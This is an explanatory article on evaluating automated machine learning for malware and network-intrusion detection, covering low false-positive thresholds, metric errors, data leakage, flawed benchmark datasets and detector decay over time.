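The search space was small. For EMBER-2018, it covered 14 depths, 15 widths and two activation functions (the formula each unit applies to its input), or 420 combinations. The software tried more than a third of them.

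On SOREL-20M, the winning network had eight layers of 1,920 units each, the greatest width allowed. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a wider network might have done better. A person who sees a winner at the edge of the range would normally extend the range and search again. That would have required a lot more computing here, since the SOREL-20M search had already taken about 5,600 minutes, or almost four days, on a machine with eight graphics processors. The EMBER-2018 search took 26 hours. The team concluded that AutoML needs more computing than training a hand-designed model, although it should save working hours.

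### A small gain on SOREL-20M

The automated network caught 96.5% of the SOREL-20M malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Brown and colleagues compared this with 92.2% for ALOHA, a network that researchers at Sophos designed by hand.

*ALOHA* (Rudd, Ducau and colleagues, 2019) reported the 92.2% more than a year before SOREL-20M existed. Its tests used different files, 7.4 million that Sophos had collected in late 2018, and a different set of features. The figure is an average over five training runs, whereas Brown and colleagues report one result.

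Harang and Rudd released five trained copies of a simplified ALOHA network with their dataset, and Nguyen and colleagues averaged the five networks' predictions to get a better baseline. This hand-designed ensemble caught 94.4% of the malware in the SOREL-20M test set at a false positive rate just under 0.1%. Against it, the automated network's advantage shrinks from 4.3 percentage points to 2.1. Out of 1,000 malicious files, the automated network misses 35 and the ensemble misses 56.

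Even this comparison has a weakness, because Brown and colleagues don't say how they set the threshold for this experiment. Nguyen and colleagues set theirs on validation data and then applied it to the test set. Many malware researchers instead choose the threshold that gives a false positive rate of exactly 0.1% on the test set, which a company couldn't do with files it hasn't received yet. Nguyen and colleagues found that this shortcut can change the reported detection rate by more than 30% in relative terms. But the error was smallest for the SOREL-20M networks, so much of the two-point gain is probably real.

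Some of the options in the search also came from human experts, the designers of ALOHA. Rudd and colleagues had found that a network learns to detect malware better if it must also predict how many antivirus products flagged a file and which tags the file has. Brown and colleagues included both extra tasks as options in the search space, and the winning network used the tag task.

### A poor result on EMBER-2018

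On EMBER-2018, the same procedure produced a network that was 95.8% accurate but caught only 41.7% of the malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Kundu, Anatharaman and Truong-Huu (2021) had already done much better with AutoML. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Automated Machine Learning Techniques for Malware Detection*, they used AutoGluon and Microsoft's Neural Network Intelligence to tune LightGBM, the decision-tree program. With the best previously known settings, LightGBM caught 86.8% of EMBER malware at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Tuning raised this to 90.0%. On newer malware from a security company, the gain was larger, from 80.8% to 87.4%, perhaps because the old settings suited those files less well.

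The most convincing gains for AutoML on malware come from Kundu and colleagues, who compared tuned and untuned models on the same data, at a false positive rate low enough for use in a product. The tuned model missed about a quarter less malware on EMBER and a third less on the company's files.

The search by Brown and colleagues couldn't have found such a model because its search space contained only neural networks. Anyone familiar with EMBER would have tried decision trees early, since the dataset comes with a LightGBM baseline. But starting with decision trees would have been a poor choice on SOREL-20M, where five averaged LightGBM models with hand-picked settings caught 52.6% of the malware when Nguyen and colleagues aimed for the 0.1% rate, compared with 94.4% for the networks. A tool that tries both kinds of model protects its user from guessing wrong, which is a good argument for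 AutoML with a broad search space.

The same network design also performed very differently on the two EMBER releases. On the 2017 data, Brown and colleagues found that it caught 95.6% of malware at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with the roughly 93% Anderson and Roth had reported for their untuned LightGBM model. Anyone who had seen only the 2017 result would have expected the automated network to beat decision trees on the 2018 files too.

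### Choosing by F1 or by loss

Brown and colleagues also tried choosing the final version of their network by lowest validation loss, the quantity that training reduces, instead of by highest F1. Detection at the 0.1% rate fell from 41.7% to 18.8%.

In the earlier example of a company that scans a million files, 1,000 of them malicious, each detector in the table would raise 999 false alarms.

| Detector tested on EMBER-2018 | Malicious files caught | Malicious files missed | Share of alarms that are right |
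|---|---|---|---|
| Automated network, final version chosen by loss | 188 | 812 | 16% |
| Automated network, final version chosen by F1 | 417 | 583 | 29% |
| LightGBM tuned with AutoGluon | 900 | 100 | 47% |

Brown and colleagues wrote that using F1 or loss can give comparable results. The results are comparable on SOREL-20M, where the two versions would catch 965 and 963 of the 1,000 malicious files. On EMBER-2018, they are close if the company tolerates a false positive rate of 1%, with 969 and 951 caught. They are not comparable at 0.1%, where one version catches more than twice as much malware as the other.

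One result for each rule doesn't show that F1 is the better score, because repeated training runs can differ a good deal at low false positive rates. When Rudd and colleagues trained their basic network five times, detection at the 0.1% rate had a standard deviation of 3.1 points, even with almost nine million training files. More likely, neither F1 nor loss has much effect on detection at that rate, so the search leaves it largely to chance.

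### How a good score can hide a useless detector

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a test set has 100,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless files, and a detector misses 4,000 of the malicious files and flags 4,000 of the harmless ones. Its F1 score is 0.960. Now suppose that 200 more harmless files, perhaps installers for some unusual program, score higher than any of the malware. F1 drops to 0.959, which would hardly affect a search. But a false positive rate of 0.1% allows only 100 false alarms, so the threshold has to be above the scores of half of those 200 files. It is then also above the scores of all the malware, so the detector catches none of it.

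Something close to this happened when Nguyen and colleagues ran tests on EMBER-2018. The last column below gives the average detection rate over false positive rates from 0 to 0.1%, calculated from the areas they published.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Average detection at 0.1% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian logistic regression | 94.7% | 0.982 | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 94.2% | 0.973 | 0% |
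| 16 LightGBM models, averaged | 94.0% | 0.986 | 61% |
| Single LightGBM model | 93.9% | 0.986 | 54% |
| Bayesian MalConv (reads raw bytes) | 91.6% | 0.975 | 41% |
| MalConv | 90.9% | 0.971 | 33% |

If an AutoML tool had chosen among these six models by accuracy, AutoGluon's default score, it would have picked one that is useless at the false-positive rate an antivirus product needs. If it had chosen by AUC, it would have picked the right one. Saad and colleagues included EMBER in their comparison of eight tools but judged the tools mainly by balanced accuracy, which also doesn't measure performance at that rate.

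AUC can also be a poor score for choosing a model. When Rudd and colleagues trained their network to predict tags as well, its AUC did not change by a statistically significant amount, but its detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.001% rose from 42.7% to 67.7%. An automated search that ranked models by AUC would therefore have had no basis for choosing the network with tags.

The automated network's 95.8% accuracy depends on a threshold that could have been better. The network caught 96.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, which works out to 98.0% accuracy on a test set that is half malicious. If both published figures are right, moving the threshold would have removed about half the errors without any further search.

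### A comparison in mismatched units

One of the measures Brown and colleagues report, the partial AUC, directly measures performance at low false positive rates. It is the area under the curve between false positive rates of 0 and 0.1%. On SOREL-20M, they report 0.966 for their network and 0.0927 for the ensemble of Nguyen and colleagues. On EMBER-2018, the figures are 0.614 for their network and 0.0605 for the averaged LightGBM models. They concluded that their networks were far ahead on both datasets.

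The tenfold gap must come from different units, because the two SOREL-20M detectors catch similar shares of malware at the end of that range (96.5% and 94.4%). Nguyen and colleagues express areas in percent, so a perfect detector would score 0.1 over a range 0.1% wide, and 0.0927 means an average detection rate of 92.7%.

The 0.614 can't be an average detection rate at all. Detection never falls as the allowed false positive rate rises, so the average over the strip can't exceed the 41.7% at its right-hand end. Brown and colleagues probably used a rescaled area. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.roc auc score*, the library's function returns a "standardized" value when the user sets a maximum false positive rate. The standard formula, for an area *A* up to a maximum rate *f*, is

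$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{A - f^2/2}{f - f^2/2}\right)$$

On this scale, random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The 0.614 then corresponds to an average detection rate of about 23%, which fits with 41.7% at the end of the strip. With all four values on the same scale, the comparison looks like this:

| Dataset | Automated network | Models tested by Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
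| SOREL-20M | 0.966 | 0.964 |
| EMBER-2018 | 0.614 | 0.803 |

The first comparison becomes a near tie, and the second reverses, with untuned decision trees well ahead of the automated network. A search algorithm did not cause this mistake, but a person can catch it by asking whether the result is plausible.

### Malware on cloud servers

Brown and colleagues had more success with a different kind of data. They ran 4,077 malicious Linux programs, one at a time, on virtual servers connected to the internet. Each run lasted ten minutes, and the malware started halfway through. Every ten seconds they recorded measurements of each process, such as memory use and network traffic, and arranged the numbers as a small grayscale image. They used DARTS, the method that gradually adjusts a mixture of operations, to design a neural network for these images. The search took about 13 hours on data from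 the idle servers.

They compared the result with six well-known image networks, three ResNets and three DenseNets. On idle servers, the automated network was 98.92% accurate and ResNet-101 98.90%, a difference of about five snapshots in the whole test set. The gap was wider on servers running a busy website. For the last three columns of the table, they set each threshold on validation data to give a false positive rate of 1%.

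| Network, on busy servers | Accuracy | Malicious snapshots caught | Actual false positive rate | Average delay before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, seven layers | 98.6% | 98.7% | 1.5% | 4 seconds |
| ResNet-101 | 98.0% | 96.5% | 1.4% | 10 seconds |
| DARTS, five layers | 97.7% | 95.6% | 1.2% | 13 seconds |
| DenseNet-121 | 97.2% | 95.6% | 1.9% | 13 seconds |
| ResNet-50 | 96.7% | 94.1% | 1.5% | 15 seconds |
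| ResNet-18 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 1.9% | 21 seconds |
| DenseNet-169 | 96.2% | 90.4% | 1.4% | 28 seconds |
| DenseNet-201 | 96.1% | 90.7% | 1.6% | 28 seconds |

The seven-layer network is clearly the best here, but part of its lead came from the researchers' intervention. They first used the five-layer setup that had worked on idle servers, and ResNet-101 beat it. They noticed the drop in performance and enlarged the network.

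The baselines were also fairly weak. All six are general-purpose image networks, and the team trained them with one shared set of hyperparameters instead of tuning each. It left out recurrent networks, which process data as a sequence, even though one had reached 99.6% accuracy on an earlier dataset of the same kind. The experiment shows that a search can beat off-the-shelf designs on unusual data, but it didn't test the search against a network that a specialist had designed for that data.

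False alarms would also be a problem. A server that sends a snapshot every ten seconds sends 8,640 a day. At a false positive rate of 1.5%, the best network would flag about 130 harmless snapshots per server per day.

### Searching for the right score directly

The obvious remedy is to make the software maximize detection at the false positive rate the user needs. Ordinary training can't do this directly, because the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate doesn't change smoothly as the network's weights change. A hyperparameter search can, because it requires only a single score for each candidate, which the user can define.

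Nguyen and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They adjusted each file's score according to how uncertain the ensemble was about it, and let software choose the size of the adjustment that gave the most detections at the target false-positive rate. On SOREL-20M, the simplest kind of adjustment raised detection slightly at a 0.1% false-positive rate, from 94.4% to 94.7% for the networks and from 52.6% to 53.2% for the decision trees. Tuning one number at a time worked, whereas a general-purpose evolutionary search over all the adjustments and thresholds together had produced solutions that weren't precise enough for such low rates.

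Choosing the right score also doesn't guarantee the right false positive rate. Nguyen and colleagues wanted a rate of at most 0.1%, so they aimed for 0.09% on the validation data to leave a margin. The unadjusted decision trees still reached 0.149% on the test files, which would mean about 1,490 false alarms in the million-file example instead of 999. The networks stayed within the 0.1% limit on the same files.

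Another obstacle is the amount of data required. Basing the threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate on 1,000 false alarms requires a million harmless files. Brown and colleagues had 120,000 validation files for EMBER-2018. If half were harmless, the 0.1% threshold would rest on about 60 false alarms, and chance alone would move that count by roughly eight in either direction. At 0.01%, the choice of the best of the 150 networks would depend on about six files. A direct search is therefore practical for companies with millions of labeled files, but much less so for the small organizations that AutoML is supposed to help.

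*AsmRAG* (2026) describes a detector that compares a program's code with similar functions from known programs. Its developers chose the operating point by testing combinations of two thresholds on validation data, requiring a false positive rate of at most 1% on harmless functions. They set the threshold for single functions to 0.70. The limit affected this choice, since a threshold of 0.65 gave a rate of 1.1%. The search covered only the thresholds of a finished detector, and its limit allowed ten times as many false positives as a limit of 0.1% would.

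*The Role of Domain-Specific Features in Malware Detection* (2026), a study of Mac malware, tuned decision-tree models by trying every combination of settings in a fixed grid. It then compared the models across the whole range of false positive rates and found that XGBoost's lead was clearest at the very low ones. This comparison at least shows users how the chosen model performs at the low rates that matter.

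The headline scores of other new detectors were measured far outside that range. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) presents MalwareFormer, a network that reads raw bytes and has an accuracy of 98.35% and a false positive rate of 1.94%. Among the million files, it would catch about 986 of the 1,000 malicious ones and raise about 19,400 false alarms. Its test set has 13,022 harmless files, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would be based on only 13 misclassified files.

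Somebody still has to decide which rate to aim for. *FDM* (2026), a framework for planning malware detectors, leaves hyperparameter tuning to software such as Optuna but treats the balance between missed malware and false alarms as a separate decision. It expresses that balance as how many times worse one missed file is than one false alarm. A tool can optimize for that ratio once somebody has set it.

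## Re-examining high scores: leakage, flawed data and over-tuning

When Saad and colleagues compared eight AutoML tools, AutoGluon scored 100% on a dataset where the other tools that finished scored between 51% and 79%. The task was to distinguish the network traffic of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, from that of harmless programs. The researchers had expected low scores because they had put malicious samples in the test data that did not appear in the training data. They examined AutoGluon's model and found that it was dominated by one column, the time at which each network event happened.

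### How a timestamp gave away the answer

The dataset stored these times as text, which AutoGluon recognized and converted to numbers. This often helps, for instance in payment data, where fraud may be more common at night. But in the ransomware data, the numbers alone were enough to separate the two classes almost perfectly. Saad and colleagues don't explain why, but the dataset's creators probably ran the ransomware and the harmless programs at different times. A decision tree could then label an event by its recording session. A random split puts events from every session into both the training and the test data, so this works equally well on both.

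This is data leakage, where the data contain information that gives away the answer but will be missing or meaningless when the model is used. All of next month's traffic will have later timestamps than the training data, so it will fall on the same side of every time threshold the tree has learned. A model that relied only on the timestamp would give all of that traffic the same label.

AutoGluon raised no error because the column was valid, the conversion worked, and the test data contained the same clue as the training data. Engineers call this a silent failure, a fault that raises no error and leaves the scores looking normal. An automated search makes such a fault more likely to matter because it favors the pipeline that best exploits the clue.

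Saad and colleagues noticed the problem with AutoGluon's perfect score because they had seven other tools for comparison and a reason to expect poor results. Someone who ran only AutoGluon would have gotten that score in less than six minutes and had little reason to doubt it.

Without the timestamp, AutoGluon's score fell to 86.94%, and its best model changed from a random forest to a weighted ensemble. The corrected score is still eight points above that of MLJAR, the next best tool, but the published table lists the original 100%. Saad and colleagues call the corrected figure "accuracy", while the table gives balanced accuracy. The two are probably comparable, since they differ by less than half a point for five other tools on this dataset.

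With the corrected score, AutoGluon's average over the nine datasets falls from 90.8% to 89.3%. It remains third, but its lead over Auto-ViML shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.1.

### An impossible score

The same study reports that PyCaret detected fake reviews, or "opinion spam", with a balanced accuracy of 97.47%. This figure can't be correct if the study's accuracy figures are correct.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the rates at which PyCaret labeled fake and genuine reviews correctly. Neither rate can exceed 100%, so if their mean is 97.47%, the lower one must be at least

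$$2 \times 97.47\% - 100\% = 94.94\%$$

Ordinary accuracy is also an average of these two rates, weighted by the number of reviews in each class. It can't be lower than the lower rate, so PyCaret's accuracy must be at least 94.94%. But the highest accuracy listed for any tool on this dataset is FLAML's 88.5%.

One mistyped digit (0.9747 for 0.8747) could explain the discrepancy, though only Saad and colleagues could confirm that. They treat the figure as real in their discussion, writing that PyCaret dominated this dataset with logistic regression while other tools relied on decision trees.

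The error affects which tool ranks first in the study. If PyCaret's true score on the reviews is no higher than 88.5%, its average falls from 94.2% to at most 93.1%. MLJAR, which averages 93.5% on the same eight datasets, would then rank first. Its lead would be too small to justify choosing it, but the change in order shows that the original ranking is of little use to a buyer.

Software can find errors of this kind. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes tests for 20 common measures, available as a free Python package. The package's paper, *mlscorecheck* (2023), gives an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative items. If a model labels 81 of the positives and 850 of the negatives correctly, its accuracy is 0.8464, its recall 0.81 and its F1 score 0.4894. A reader can use the software to check whether any whole numbers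 of correct predictions could produce all three scores. An F1 of 0.55 with the same accuracy and recall would fail this check.

Such a test can prove that either the numbers or the assumed test setup is wrong, but not which one. It also wouldn't have caught the timestamp, because a score of 100% on both measures is consistent.

### Why the winner of a search looks too good

Even with clean data and correct arithmetic, the best validation score in a search is usually too high. Suppose that software tries 150 pipelines, all of which would label 90% of new files correctly, and scores each on 1,000 validation files. Chance makes the scores differ. The standard deviation of one score is

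$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095$$

or just under one percentage point. If the pipelines make their errors independently, the highest of the 150 scores will be about 2.64 standard deviations above the true value on average. The expected best score is then

$$0.90 + 2.64 \times 0.0095 \approx 0.925$$

The search therefore reports 92.5% accuracy for a pipeline whose true accuracy is 90%. The extra 2.5 points come from picking the highest score among 150 equally accurate candidates, whose scores differ only by chance. The next table shows how this bias, in percentage points, depends on the number of pipelines and the amount of validation data.

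| Pipelines tried | 1,000 validation files | 10,000 files | 100,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 150 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The bias from selecting the pipeline with the best validation score depends much more on the amount of validation data than on the number of pipelines tried. Trying 1,000 pipelines instead of 10 roughly doubles the bias, while using a hundred times more validation data cuts it to a tenth.

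In practice the bias is smaller, because the pipelines' errors are not independent. The software normally scores all of them on the same files, and a file that is hard for one pipeline tends to be hard for the others. If the validation files are easy, every score goes up together, which doesn't help any one pipeline win. Only luck that differs between pipelines contributes to the bias. If the correlation between any two pipelines' scores is ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, it would be 1.1 points instead of 2.5. The shared luck can still make the winning score about a point too high or too low.

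The problem is much worse for rare attacks. On the NSL-KDD intrusion data, several of the tools that Silva and colleagues tested had only about ten user-to-root attacks for judging each candidate pipeline. If 150 pipelines could each detect half of such attacks and their errors were independent, the best of them would catch about nine of the ten on average. The user would see a detection rate of about 90% for a model whose true rate is 50%.

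Scoring only the winner on an untouched test set removes the bias. In the first example, the expected score is 90% again, since the test files played no part in choosing the pipeline. This works only once, because if the user dislikes the result, changes something and tests again, the test set becomes another validation set. A test set also doesn't protect against leaks like the timestamp if it contains the same clue.

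The search did no harm in the example because all the pipelines were equally good, but a search can also pick a pipeline that is worse than one it rejected. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) calls this kind of overfitting "overtuning" and finds that it is usually mild, but in about 10% of cases the settings that looked best had a higher error on new data than the default settings or the first ones tried.

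People add more trials when they experiment with data preparation by hand, for example by trying several ways to fill in missing values. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) treats these choices as hyperparameters too, which means they can also cause over-tuning. Researchers have suggested remedies, such as using a different split for each evaluation, but have not agreed on a standard one.

### Experts make the same mistakes

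Specialists often make these errors too, which weakens one argument for keeping a specialist on every project. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from the previous ten years of leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls. They found at least three in every paper.

The most common problem was sampling bias, where the data don't represent the real task. It was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Data snooping came next, at 73%. This means training with information that would not be available in practice, for example by using the test set to choose features or by mixing past and future samples. More than half of the papers also had unsuitable performance measures, tests confined to the laboratory, or too little attention to attackers who target the model itself.

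These shares come from a hand-picked set of papers, so they don't give the error rate for the whole field. They could be too low, since the reviewers counted a pitfall only when the paper or its data and code clearly showed it. Two people reviewed each paper, and a third settled disputes. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors. Of the 135 contacted, 49 replied, and all 49 agreed that their paper might have at least one of the problems. They named 2.8 on average.

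AutoML can help with some of this. One of the ten pitfalls is choosing hyperparameters or thresholds on the test data, and 62% of the surveyed authors considered it easy to avoid. Arp and colleagues say that strictly separating the data is enough to avoid it. A tool that makes its own validation split and never sees the test set enforces that separation, even if its user doesn't know why it matters. Another common mistake, this time in data preparation, is to calculate word weights for text over the whole dataset before splitting it. A tool can avoid this by calculating them on the training part only. But it can't do anything about steps carried out before it received the data.

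Sampling bias enters the data before the tool runs, as Arp and colleagues showed with Android apps. They trained a published malware detector, DREBIN, on harmless apps from Google's store and malware from Chinese app stores. It caught 96.4% of the malware in the test data. When the malware also came from Google's store, it caught only 84.6%. Accuracy fell much less, from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten of every eleven apps were harmless. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned where each app came from.

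Arp and colleagues also used AutoML to check VulDeePecker, an expert-built neural network that looks for security flaws in program code. At a false positive rate of 2.9%, VulDeePecker found 81.8% of the flawed snippets in a public dataset. An ensemble from the AutoML tool auto-sklearn found 89.4%, and a simple linear model that counted short sequences of code symbols found 96.3%.

The simple model may have scored well by using quirks in the dataset rather than by recognising security flaws. Some buffer sizes (the amount of memory a program sets aside) occurred almost only in safe code. Of 116 snippets with a buffer size of 32, for example, 115 were safe. The researchers concluded that VulDeePecker relied on quirks like these, which the simpler models could also use. The comparison showed that the dataset couldn't justify a complex network. Arp and colleagues recommend AutoML for such comparisons,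 as a minimum standard for new methods, but add that these tools "can certainly not replace experienced data analysts".

### Flawed intrusion data

The best-documented defects are in network intrusion datasets such as CICIDS2017, on which Yang and Shami tested their automated system. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen went back to the dataset's raw network recordings and found that 25.9% of its records were meaningless fragments.

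The fragments came from an error in how the program that produced CICIDS2017 handled the end of internet connections. Under TCP, each side sends a closing message when it has finished, and the connection ends only after both have done so. The program closed its record at the first closing message. The few packets that followed became a separate record with the same label as the original connection, so the last packets of an attack counted as another attack.

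The labels were also flawed, because the dataset's creators labeled a record as an attack if it involved the computers used in an attack at the time of that attack, without checking what had happened. A simulated botnet's controller rejected two out of three connection attempts from infected machines, yet these failed connections still counted as botnet traffic. Another attack tool, DoS Hulk, was supposed to exhaust a web server by holding connections open, but the version used for the dataset sent the server instructions to close them.

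Engelen and colleagues rejoined the fragments and relabeled attack records in which the attacker had sent no data. They then trained a random forest on the original and the corrected data.

| Type of traffic | Original records | Corrected records | Original F1 | Corrected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
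| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Slow HTTP denial of service | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| All traffic (weighted average) | 2.83 million | about 2.27 million | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The overall score didn't change, although the model had gone from missing more than half of the botnet traffic to catching nearly all of it. The first three attacks in the table make up only 0.15% of the original records, so even a model that missed all of them could be more than 99.8% accurate. (The result for cross-site scripting is also uncertain, because only about seven of the corrected records were in the test set.)

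These defects make very small differences between models hard to interpret. Yang and Shami's system made 36 fewer errors per 100,000 connections than LightGBM. If they used the original records, about 25,900 of every 100,000 were leftover fragments. The extra accuracy could come from recognizing these fragments slightly better, which would be useless on a real network.

Other researchers have confirmed problems with the dataset. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports flaws in the labels and traffic capture. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extends the review to the dataset's 2018 successor.

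*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) found questionable design choices in all seven of the popular intrusion datasets it examined, including two that Saad and colleagues had used. In one of those two, UNSW-NB15, the network protocol and the packet's "time to live" are enough to separate attacks from normal traffic with 98% accuracy. Time to live is a number that limits how many routers a packet may pass through. Its starting value depends on the operating system, and the attacked machines ran a different mix of systems from the others. All eight AutoML tools scored between 98.0% and 99.5% on UNSW-NB15, and Saad and colleagues themselves warned analysts to be cautious about data on which every tool does so well.

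Flood and colleagues also found an expert-built system, CADE, with the same fault as AutoGluon's ransomware model. CADE is a neural network meant to detect attacks unlike any in its training data. Its developers tested it on the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017, where each attack took place within a short period, and they left the timestamp in. Flood and colleagues repeated the test with and without the timestamp, on the original data and on a version with corrected labels and features. The table gives F1 scores for three attacks, each left out of training in turn.

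| New attack | Original data, with timestamp | Original data, without | Corrected data, with timestamp | Corrected data, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing over SSH | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| DoS Hulk | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On the original data, most of CADE's success came from the timestamp, and because of this leak, readers couldn't judge from the published scores whether the method worked. On the corrected data, it detected two of the three attacks almost perfectly without any timestamp, so the leak doesn't prove that the method is useless.

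Few researchers look for such faults. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers that used these datasets, most from leading conferences, and found that almost none had inspected the raw network recordings. New datasets may not solve the problem, since many recent ones remain largely unknown and unanalyzed (Goldschmidt and Chudá, *Network Intrusion Datasets*, 2025).

### Which checks software can do

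Software can detect some forms of leakage by analyzing a data scientist's code without running it. Yang and Lewis (2022) describe such a program in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*. They applied it to more than 100,000 public notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results, and found that leakage was widespread.

*LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) brings this kind of analysis to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. It looks for three problems:

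- **Overlap**: the same examples are in both the training and the test data.
- **Preprocessing leakage**: the code calculates something from all the data, such as an average for rescaling, before it splits them.
- **Multi-test leakage**: the code uses the same test data repeatedly, for instance to choose between models.

The tool lists each instance it finds and can rewrite the notebook to remove it. This helps people who write their own pipelines, but an AutoML user may write only a few lines of code, or none in a cloud service, which leaves little for the tool to analyze. It also wouldn't have found the timestamp leak, which was in the data rather than the code.

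Flood and colleagues look for leaks in the data by training a small random forest on one column at a time and recording how well each column alone identifies an attack. If one column does almost perfectly, somebody should find out why. An AutoML tool could run this simple test before every search with little extra computation, and the test would very probably have flagged the ransomware timestamp.

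The warnings are hard to act on. In CICIDS2017, the best single column had an F1 score of at least 0.91 for 11 of the 12 attack types with enough records to test. A tool that dropped every such column might have little left, and would also lose some good evidence.

Engelen and colleagues give an example of each kind. In the original CICIDS2017 data, their random forest recognized botnet traffic by connection-reset packets, a sign that the infected machine had failed to reach its controller. In the corrected data, it recognized the slow HTTP attack by the time between packets. That attack sends fragments of a request at intervals, so the delay is part of the attack and a human analyst would look for it too. Both features were predictive, so telling them apart requires knowing how the attacks work.

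Even a timestamp can be a legitimate feature. Flood and colleagues mention UGR'16, a network dataset where traffic may follow regular cycles, so the time of day can be useful. Always deleting timestamps would prevent the ransomware error but would sometimes discard evidence. Engelen and colleagues do advise removing them from CICIDS2017, along with the addresses of the computers involved. Removing both is probably the better default for a beginner, but a tool would still have to recognize such columns whatever they are called.

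Automatic checks of the labels are less reliable. One of Flood and colleagues' tests flags attack records that went to ports normally used by background services, such as web address lookup. It exposed real labeling errors in UNSW-NB15, but had a false positive rate of about 20% on CTU-13, a botnet dataset they had set aside to try out their method, because some of the malware really did use those services. Another test compares each record's label with those of its nearest neighbors. Many disagreements can mean that the labels are wrong or that the attack is hard to distinguish from normal traffic.

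Flood and colleagues therefore also examined the data by hand. They grouped records with nearly the same port and data volumes, which reduced tens of thousands of records to a few clusters per attack. They then took an example from each cluster, located it in the raw recording and asked six questions about it, including whether the label fitted the behavior and whether the attack had taken place. Often the attack had not taken place. In several datasets, the attacker had sent traffic to closed ports, and the records of these failed attempts were nearly identical. A random split puts some of these records in the training data and others in the test data, so a model can score well by memorizing them. None of the 38 papers gave any sign that its authors knew some of the attacks had failed.

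## Tests over time: changing attacks and automatic retraining

Attackers keep changing their malware, so a detector has to recognize programs that did not exist when its developers trained it. Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't test this, because it puts programs from the same malware family (a group of programs that share much of their code) in both sets. A model may be tested on files from March after training on related files from June.

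This future knowledge can greatly inflate test scores. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *TESSERACT*, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They tested DREBIN, which Arp and colleagues later used to demonstrate sampling bias, and MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls Android's functions. With random ten-fold cross-validation, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the team trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

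Part of this drop may be due to smaller training sets, since cross-validation trained each model on about 117,000 apps, while the year 2014 supplied only about 58,000. But DREBIN scored 0.76 in a test that included apps older than its training data, which suggests that malware from before the training period is easier to detect than malware from after it.

### Three rules for a realistic test

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules. Every training file must be older than every test file. The malicious and harmless files in each test period must come from the same dates. The share of malware in the test data must be close to the share in real use, which they estimated at 10% for Android apps.

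The second rule is easy to break, because researchers often get malware from one source and harmless apps from another. If all the malware is older, a model can identify harmless apps by their use of newer Android functions. The resulting scores are unreliable and can be too high or too low. In the 2018 tests, breaking the rule raised DREBIN's score from 0.58 to 0.77. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on a larger dataset in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, and there breaking the rule lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.30.

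Breaking the third rule can hide the decay completely. When Pendlebury and colleagues made 90% of both the training and test apps malicious, MaMaDroid's F1 score was 0.96, even though the test apps were newer than the training apps. A detector that calls every app malicious would do almost as well on that test. Its precision would be 0.9 and its recall 1, so its F1 score would be

$$\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 1}{0.9 + 1} \approx 0.95$$

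DREBIN scored 0.94 in the same test, slightly worse than flagging everything.

To compare detectors over a long period, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time, or AUT. It is the area under the curve of a score such as F1, plotted month by month:

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{f_1 + f_N}{2} + \sum_{k=2}^{N-1} f_k\right)$$

Here *f*ₖ is the score in month *k* and *N* is the number of months. The first and last months each count half as much as the others. A perfect detector has an AUT of 1. A detector that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months has the same AUT, 0.6, as one that scores 0.6 every month, although the first is getting worse and probably needs replacing. Users should therefore look at the monthly scores as well.

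The rules can also change which model looks best. MaMaDroid had the highest scores in the original papers. In cross-validation on Pendlebury and colleagues' own data, DREBIN scored about the same as a neural network that used the same features. Over the two test years, the neural network did best, with an AUT of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. An AutoML tool that compares candidates on a random split is liable to choose a model that does worse on later data.

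### How detectors decay

Kan and colleagues extended the test to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They again trained the models on apps from 2014 and left them unchanged for the next four years. The table gives the AUT for F1 in each year.

| Test period | DREBIN | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation (F1) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
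| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The neural network was ahead in the second year, but over all four years the two models were practically equal, at 0.50 and 0.49.

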